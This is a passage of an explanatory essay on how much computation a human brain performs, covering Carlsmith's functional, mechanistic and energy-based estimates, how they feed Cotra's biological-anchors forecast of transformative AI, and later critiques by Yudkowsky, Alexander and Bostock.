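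Some of the experts doubted that classification is the right description of what the visual system does. Vision researcher Kate Storrs told Carlsmith that naming the main object in an image is a tiny part of its work. She thinks of vision as building a description of a three-dimensional world that a person can move through and act on, and guesses that recognising objects comes on top of that. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Marblestone, a scientist then at Google DeepMind, suggests that the visual cortex might instead be predicting future inputs and rewards. He considers any estimate from this kind of comparison highly uncertain.

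Carlsmith did try to find some quantitative basis for the brain share. Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 neurons in monkey V1. In only about half of them did the image account for more than 15% of the variation in firing, and in those it accounted for about 28% on average. Networks trained on object recognition could predict about half of that 28%. If the image explains nothing in the remaining neurons, the networks explain

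**0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.07**

or 7% of the variation in V1 as a whole. That is seven times the 1% of V1 in the high scenario. If 7% of V1's capacity really went to classification, the brain share would be about 0.02% to 0.2%, somewhat above the middle scenario's. But variation in firing is not the same thing as computing capacity, and Kording's point about transistors applies here too.

Newer models of the visual cortex haven't made this kind of figure much more reliable. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 image classifiers, including EfficientNet-B2, and compared each with recordings from monkeys. As training computation grew, the match with neurons levelled off at about 0.48, where 1 is the best possible score. The match with human behaviour, meaning which objects people and networks confused with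 one another, kept improving slowly. On the fitted curve, ten times as much training computation removes about 13% of the remaining gap.

They also found that EfficientNets and similar networks matched the neurons quite well before any training, so some of the resemblance must come from how engineers wire these networks rather than from learning to recognise objects. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) reports that, for V1, an untrained network gets close to a trained one only when the formula can use hundreds of its units to predict each neuron. Even random features can produce a respectable score when that many are combined.

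The score also barely distinguishes one network from another. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compared a wide range of current vision models with scans of people watching natural videos, and very different models matched the visual cortex about equally well. Larger models trained on brain recordings do predict activity better. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) describes a model that predicts brain scans from hundreds of people, with accuracy still rising as the data grow. But the model treats the brain as a passive observer, leaving out the link between vision and action. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025), which discusses a similar model of mouse visual cortex, warns that better prediction doesn't guarantee that a model has found the brain's own mechanisms. None of these scores measures what fraction of the visual cortex's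 work a classifier does.

Carlsmith's biggest worry is that this fraction may not exist. He asks, "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" A wheelbarrow and a horse can both move a load, but the question may have no sensible answer, because a wheelbarrow doesn't do a separable part of what legs do. In that case, even saying that the fraction is at least a millionth would make no sense. If classifiers are related to the visual cortex in this way, choosing a very small brain share doesn't make the estimate cautious.

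Carlsmith gives the best reply. He argues that if brain scans and recordings from single neurons show parallels between classifiers and the visual cortex, then the share of the brain matched to a classifier should be big enough to explain those parallels, to the extent that assigning a share makes sense at all. Results from untrained networks weaken this argument, since some of the parallels appear in networks that can't yet recognise anything.

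The resources the brain uses for a task may also be a poor guide to the FLOP the task needs. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head takes a great many spikes, but a computer does it in one FLOP. Carlsmith thinks recognising objects is a fairer test, because evolution shaped the brain to spot predators and food, not to do long multiplication.

### What full human performance would cost

A system that matches people on ImageNet matches only part of their ability to recognise objects. The test has 1,000 categories, while one deliberately generous estimate is that people can tell apart 30,000 kinds of object. People also know about 5,000 faces on average and can recognise particular things, such as their own mug.

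Classifiers of that period were also brittle. Someone who knew how a network worked could make it mistake a school bus for an ostrich by changing the image very slightly. Such images are called adversarial examples. One standard network also got only about 2% right on a set of unaltered photographs chosen because they fool classifiers. It isn't clear how much better people are, since some adversarial images also sway people who see them only briefly, and testing people as thoroughly would require inspecting and adjusting the connections in their brains.

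Networks also generalised poorly to pictures unlike those they had trained on. Their performance fell by 40 to 45% on ObjectNet, a test set of everyday objects in less typical settings. BiT-L, a larger network, later reached 80% accuracy on ObjectNet when allowed five guesses.

Classifiers had some advantages over people. When people saw pictures for only a fifth of a second, classifiers beat them by more than five percentage points on undistorted images, although people generally did better on distorted ones. Classifiers may also recognize more dog breeds. Carlsmith still finds the human advantages more impressive.

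He bases his three adjustments on differences like these:

- The factor of 10 allows for input size. A typical classifier takes in about 150,000 values, while the optic nerve has about a million fibres. Computing cost grows roughly in proportion to the input, which gives a factor of about seven, rounded up.
- The factor of 100 is roughly the extra cost of running BiT-L, which needs about 2e11 FLOP per image.
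- The factor of 1,000 allows another tenfold for whatever improvement is still missing. Carlsmith says that he pulled this number "out of thin air" and that it isn't an upper bound.

The right adjustment could also be smaller than it looks. Many multiplications in a neural network are by zero, and hardware could skip them. Engineers can often shrink a trained network with little loss of accuracy, though EfficientNet-B2 was already efficient.

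Choosing a different task would have changed the result more. Object detection means finding several objects in a picture and marking where each one is, which seems closer to what people do when they look at a scene. EfficientDet-D7, one of the best detectors in 2020, needed 3e11 FLOP per image, 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. If nothing else changed, the middle estimate would rise to between 3e17 and 3e18. But the other inputs probably would change, because a detector does more of the visual cortex's work than a classifier. Its brain share should be larger, and it might need a smaller adjustment. Nobody knows whether these changes would cancel out the extra computation.

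### Reading the estimate backwards

Because the inputs are so uncertain, Carlsmith also works backward from a result to the assumptions needed to produce it. His mechanistic estimates run up to 1e17 FLOP/s. To get an estimate substantially above that from EfficientNet-B2, one has to assume roughly that the classifier uses only a thousandth of the computing power of a model that would cover just 1% of V1.

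A model that needs a thousand times as much computation as the classifier uses 1e13 FLOP/s. If V1 has 1% of the brain's neurons, which is about the middle of Carlsmith's range, then 1% of V1 is 0.0001 of the brain. Dividing 1e13 by 0.0001 gives 1e17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. An estimate well above 1e17 would require an even larger adjustment or an even smaller share of the brain.

Carlsmith finds those assumptions demanding enough to count as weak evidence that 1e17 isn't far too low. But they are demanding only if the classifier is a reasonable starting point. EfficientDet-D7 uses 3e12 FLOP/s at ten images a second. If it covered 1% of V1, an adjustment factor of just over 3 would bring the estimate to 1e17. Someone who takes the wheelbarrow objection seriously would learn nothing from the exercise, because it still assumes that a network covers some definite part of V1.

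### Speech, translation and sound

Others have applied the same reasoning to different tasks. Drexler's estimates appear in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. Lloyd Watts developed the sound-locating software that Kurzweil used. *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, by Gunnar Zarncke, looks at vision again using a newer classifier, CoAtNet-7.

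| Source | Task and system | System's cost per second | Brain share | Whole brain per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drexler (2019) | Transcribing speech, Deep Speech 2 | 1e9 FLOP | at least 0.1% | 1e12 FLOP |
| Drexler (2019) | Translating a sentence a second, Google Neural Machine Translation | 1e11 FLOP | 1% | 1e13 FLOP |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Locating sounds, Watts's software | 1e11 calculations | at least 0.1% | 1e14 calculations |
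| Zarncke | Classifying images, CoAtNet-7 | 2.6e13 FLOP | 0.3% | 8e15 FLOP |

For speech, Drexler assumed that the relevant cortex is at least 1% of the brain and that transcription uses a tenth of it. For translation, he assumed that people use as much as 1% of the brain's activity on vocabulary, syntax and idiom, excluding any broader understanding of the text. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, his comparisons suggest that the brain's basic functional capacity is below 1e15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check Drexler's or Kurzweil's figures.

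All four calculations use a performance adjustment of 1, which treats the machine as already as good as the brain at its task. That was generous to the systems of the time. Zarncke also looked into using speech recognition and noted that it still fell short of people, who can follow one voice in a crowded room. With the adjustment of 100 from Carlsmith's middle scenario, Drexler's two estimates would be 1e14 and 1e15.

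Zarncke's calculation is the most similar to Carlsmith's. CoAtNet-7 uses 2.6e12 FLOP per image, or 2.6e13 FLOP/s at ten images a second. Zarncke compared it with V1 alone, assuming that V1 has 280 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Multiplying 2.6e13 FLOP/s by the ratio of about 307 gives 8e15 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

Zarncke's estimate falls within Carlsmith's middle scenario, but only by coincidence, because the two rest on different assumptions. Zarncke assumes the classifier does everything V1 does. Using EfficientNet-B2 in the same calculation gives 3e12, about 2,600 times lower. The two image classifiers need such different amounts of computation because one group of designers wanted an efficient network and the other wanted the most accurate one it could build. A newer and better classifier therefore doesn't necessarily give a better estimate of the brain's computing power.

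Zarncke also came to doubt the comparison. The eye has about 120 million rods, the photoreceptors that work in dim light, while the classifier's picture has about 250,000 pixels. The visual system also assembles a scene from blurred fragments as the eyes move, and tracks how the scene changes. After gathering most of the data, Zarncke rejected the starting assumption that an algorithm already covered a region of the brain, but published the numbers anyway in case they interested someone.

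Few published estimates of this kind use more recent systems. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopted Carlsmith's figure of 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain instead of calculating a new one. Current language models can do far more than the systems of 2020, but it would be even harder to say what share of the brain to compare them with. They can translate, write software and answer questions on almost any subject, and no single region of the brain does all of this.

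## Comparison with the other methods, and the role in biological anchors

Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method. He uses the functional estimates mainly to check whether that method's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s is much too low.

### Counting spikes

The mechanistic method assumes that what happens inside a cell matters to the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can leave out most of the cell's chemistry. Carlsmith adds up the cost of ordinary signalling between neurons, of learning and of any other signalling. For the synapses, the sum is

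**1e13 to 1e15 spikes arriving per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s**

One FLOP per spike at a synapse might be enough because, learning aside, the spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by the synapse's weight, which takes one addition. Allowing 100 FLOP leaves room for details such as the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, for which Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP.

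Several older estimates assumed that neurons fire about 100 times a second. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 times a second, mostly because the brain's energy supply limits how often neurons can fire. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

A model also has to determine when each neuron fires. This may take a lot of computation even though synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, because the model may have to check every neuron every millisecond, whether or not any spikes arrive. For the whole brain, the simplest unit in artificial networks, updated every 10 milliseconds, would require 1e13 FLOP/s. A simplified spiking model by Izhikevich would require 1e15. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic description of the currents through a neuron's membrane, would require 1e17, which Carlsmith thinks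 is more than is necessary. The range for firing is therefore again 1e13 to 1e17. Learning might roughly double the total, as Pearlmutter guessed.

The largest uncertainty about firing comes from dendrites, which may compute on their own. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained a network to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, and the network needed about 2e10 FLOP/s. Multiplying by 1e11 neurons gives 2e21 FLOP/s for the brain. When they removed one type of receptor from the simulation, a much smaller network was enough. Carlsmith doesn't treat the study as strong evidence, partly because it is a single result and partly because Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might do the same job.

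Amodei offered a reason to expect dendrites to add little computation. They branch like a tree, which limits how many separate operations they can perform on their inputs. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies one further operation that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own 10-FLOP operation, raises the total only to 1,120. But this example counts computation for every input at every time step, while Carlsmith's estimate counts it only for spikes. A model that had to update 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron at every step could therefore need 100 or 1,000 times more computation than he allows.

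The mechanistic and functional methods also share some evidence. To judge whether simple neuron models are good enough, Carlsmith looks at how well various models predict the activity of real neurons. Many of his examples come from the retina, including the two networks behind his high retina-based estimates. If no smaller network could predict a ganglion cell's activity, both methods would give higher estimates.

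### Energy and communication

The limit method needs no theory of what neurons do. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, which at body temperature is about 3e-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most

**20 ÷ 3e-21 ≈ 7e21 bits per second**

In 2016, Sandberg calculated a limit of 1.6e22 using 1.3e-21 joules per bit, which is less than half the value the usual formula gives at that temperature. The difference hardly matters because the bound is so loose.

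Converting 7e21 bit erasures per second into a ceiling on FLOP/s requires assuming that a computer can reproduce the brain's work with no more than about one FLOP for each bit the brain erases. That seems likely, since a FLOP on an ordinary chip handles 16 or 32 bits at once and erases many bits in the process. But physics doesn't guarantee it. A computation can in principle run without erasing anything, in which case its energy use doesn't limit how much arithmetic is needed to copy it. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the bound, though he doesn't consider the method conclusive. Some of the arguments that persuade him don't depend on Landauer's principle.

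The brain is probably far from this limit. Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 1e5 to 1e8 times the thermodynamic minimum. If that ratio applied to all 20 watts the brain uses, it would handle only about 7e13 to 7e16 bits a second, which happens to fall within the mechanistic range.

Carlsmith discusses the communication method only briefly and hasn't vetted its results. A comparison with the V100 graphics chip suggests 1e14 FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts got 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s from a supercomputer benchmark that measures how many links of a large network a machine can follow each second. AI Impacts estimated the brain's rate at 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 links a second, and found that computers can do about 600 FLOP for every link they follow.

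Those figures for the brain are the product of AI Impacts' own estimates of synapses (1.8e14 to 3.2e14) and firing rates (0.1 to 2 a second). This version of the communication method therefore starts from the same spike count as the mechanistic method, but assumes 600 FLOP per spike instead of 1 to 100. So its rough agreement with the top of the mechanistic range isn't independent support.

| Method | Whole brain, FLOP/s | What it has to assume | How it can fail |
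| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanistic | 1e13 to 1e17 | Spikes and fairly simple neuron models capture what matters | Dendrites or cell chemistry do far more computing |
| Functional, retina | 1e12 to 1e20 | The rest of the brain resembles the retina | Cortex works differently, or the retina models are wasteful |
| Functional, visual cortex | 1e13 to 3e17 | A classifier does a definite share of the cortex's work | No such share exists |
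| Limit | At most about 7e21 | One FLOP or less can replace each erased bit | Copying the brain takes many FLOP per erased bit |
| Communication | 1e14 or less; 1e16 to 3e17 | Brains and computers strike a similar balance between moving data and computing | The balance is very different |

Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is required at under 10%. That threshold is a little below both the limit method's bound and the figure implied by Beniaguev's network, so anyone who accepts the network's figure as the requirement must disagree with him. Within the mechanistic method, he finds the case for a lower estimate stronger than the case for a higher one, but notes that showing an amount is enough is generally easier than showing it is necessary.

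### From the brain to a training run

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used the brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, then projected when someone could afford that much. A transformative model is one that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. The framework has six "anchors", each a different guess about what the training would resemble. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, gives the anchors' medians and weights in a 2022 summary.

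| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight | Role of the human brain's FLOP/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% | Multiplied by the length of a childhood and youth |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e32 | 15% | Sets the size of the model |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% | Sets the size of the model |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e37 | 20% | Sets the size of the model |
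| Genome | 1e33 | 10% | Sets the FLOP/s, but not the number of parameters |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% | None; the sum uses nematode worms |

The last 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are much too low. Anchors that use the human brain's FLOP/s receive 80% of the total weight.

Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 1e15 FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's best guess. Carlsmith based that guess on the kind of brain model that best fits the mechanistic evidence, so the functional estimates can have had little influence on it. Cotra then assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, 1e16, because the neural networks of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain. This figure is per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second.

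The lifetime anchor treats growing up as a training run. Thirty-two years is about 1e9 seconds, so before any adjustments the sum is

**1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP**

Google's PaLM language model was trained by 2022 with about 2.5e24 FLOP and wasn't transformative, so 1e24 FLOP was too low with the methods of the time. Epoch AI reports a starting figure of about 1e27 FLOP for this anchor, which presumably already includes a large allowance for machines learning less efficiently than children. Cotra's final median was ten times higher than that, and she still gave the anchor a weight of only 5%.

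The neural network anchors take the brain only as a guide to the size of the model. Cotra divided 1e16 by about 30, based on how much computing existing networks do per parameter (an adjustable number in the network). This gives about 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The training cost is then

**training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of horizons**

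The horizon length is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It might be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company. The number of horizons is how many of these stretches training needs, and it grows with the number of parameters. In the medium case, the middle of the range is about 3e4 subjective seconds, so the median of 3e34 FLOP corresponds to roughly 1e14 horizons.

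An error in the brain estimate therefore affects the anchors differently. If the brain needs ten times more FLOP/s than Cotra assumed, the lifetime anchor goes up tenfold. The neural network anchors go up by more, because the model takes ten times as much compute to run and also has ten times as many parameters to train. If the data required grew in proportion to the parameters, the increase would be a hundredfold. Still, Cotra considered horizon length the biggest source of uncertainty, as it could be anywhere from a second to several years.

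### Bees and image classifiers

In a comparison that resembles the functional method, Cotra also argued that computer vision models were about as good as bees at visual tasks and used about as much computing power. If machines match small brains with similar computing power, it is more plausible that they could match large brains in the same way.

Eleni Shor, then an intern at Open Philanthropy, tested this claim in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, which the account guicost posted. In a 2004 experiment, bees flew into a maze, saw a sample picture and then chose among four others. They had learned only to find exact matches, but when they had to find a picture of the same kind, such as another landscape, they chose correctly about 60% of the time, while guessing would have given 25%. Shor estimated that the bees would score about 55% with five options, and compared this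 with a network's 72.8% on a five-option task with similarly blurry images.

The network needed about 2e7 FLOP per image. For the bee, Shor applied Carlsmith's mechanistic figures to a brain with a million neurons and a billion synapses, which gives 1.3e10 FLOP/s. About a third of that is for the mushroom bodies, which handle much of a bee's visual processing and learning. At five seconds per choice, the mushroom bodies would use about 2e10 FLOP, a thousand times what the network used.

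Shor then lowered the estimate of the computing power needed to run a transformative model accordingly, from 1e16 to between 1e10 and 1e14 FLOP/s. In Cotra's model, this moved the median date from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor advised moving it only to 2045, because the comparison overstates how much computation the bees use for the task. It has the brain share problem again, since it assigns the whole of the mushroom bodies to one task, although bees use them for much else. If the task needs only a thousandth of that tissue, the bee and the network use the same amount of computation. The figure of five seconds was also close to a guess.

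Cotra had other grounds for expecting machines to be less efficient than brains. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026) relays David Schneider-Joseph's criticism that an estimate of about two and a half orders of magnitude relied on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they contain little information about the state of machine learning in 2020.

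### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole approach in 2021. He argued that the brain's computation is a poor guide to what an AI will need, because the two may work very differently. According to Scott Alexander's summary in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Yudkowsky expected a new approach to make the calculations irrelevant, just as no extra spending would have built an airliner before people knew how to fly. He also thought this new approach would come sooner than the 2050s, since people would be looking for it.

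Holden Karnofsky, who had explained the framework to general readers in *Forecasting transformative AI*, replied that its main value was in putting a rough upper bound on the date. Epoch AI also calls it a "soft upper bound", because training one enormous model is a brute-force approach and someone may find a more efficient one. This reading fits Carlsmith's estimate, which was always meant as an amount of computation that would be enough. But accepting it concedes a good deal to Yudkowsky, who objected to using the framework's median as a forecast. Also, an upper bound on the computation needed to *run* a model isn't an upper bound on the computation needed to train it.

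Alexander thinks later events support the method more than its conclusion. Progress has come largely from more computing power, as Cotra expected, and no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky described had appeared by February 2026. But a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer looked plausible. Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress, meaning improvements that let developers get the same result with less computation. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, but the actual figure was about 200%. In the study of image classifiers that was Cotra's main source, the computation needed for a fixed level of accuracy halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than this because a transformative task would be harder to optimise for, and said that this part of the model had received the least research.

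The brain estimate had a limited effect on the forecast. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that the computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, has been growing about 10.7-fold a year. As long as that growth continues, a tenfold error in the training requirement shifts the forecast date by about a year. He also says that dropping every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the forecast.

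J Bostock sided with Yudkowsky in *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026). Bostock argues that averaging several estimates reduces error if each is a noisy measurement of the right thing, but not if the method that produces them isn't grounded in reality. The example is the evolution anchor, where over 90% of the computation comes from nematodes, whose nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how hard it was for humans to evolve. Bostock also argues that we shouldn't trust the middle anchors just because the two extreme ones cancel out. Bostock thinks the recent practice of letting models compute for longer before they answer is the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind, while Alexander thinks it was too small to qualify.

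This criticism applies less directly to the brain estimate than to the evolution anchor. A person's brain at least performs the tasks in question, and Carlsmith's figure doesn't depend on how the brain evolved. Yudkowsky's objection to the next step is harder to answer, because neuroscience doesn't establish how much training an artificial system of that size would need.

### What forecasters use now

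Cotra's method of comparing the computation required with the growth of computing power has outlasted the anchors. According to *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, praised the model but replaced the anchors with his own estimates of the computation required.

Forecasters can also now measure AI systems directly. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten that the AI Futures Project guessed AI would begin to speed up its own development in earnest once it could handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months. By his account, AI systems in February 2026 were working through tasks that take people hours and were close to managing ones that take a day.
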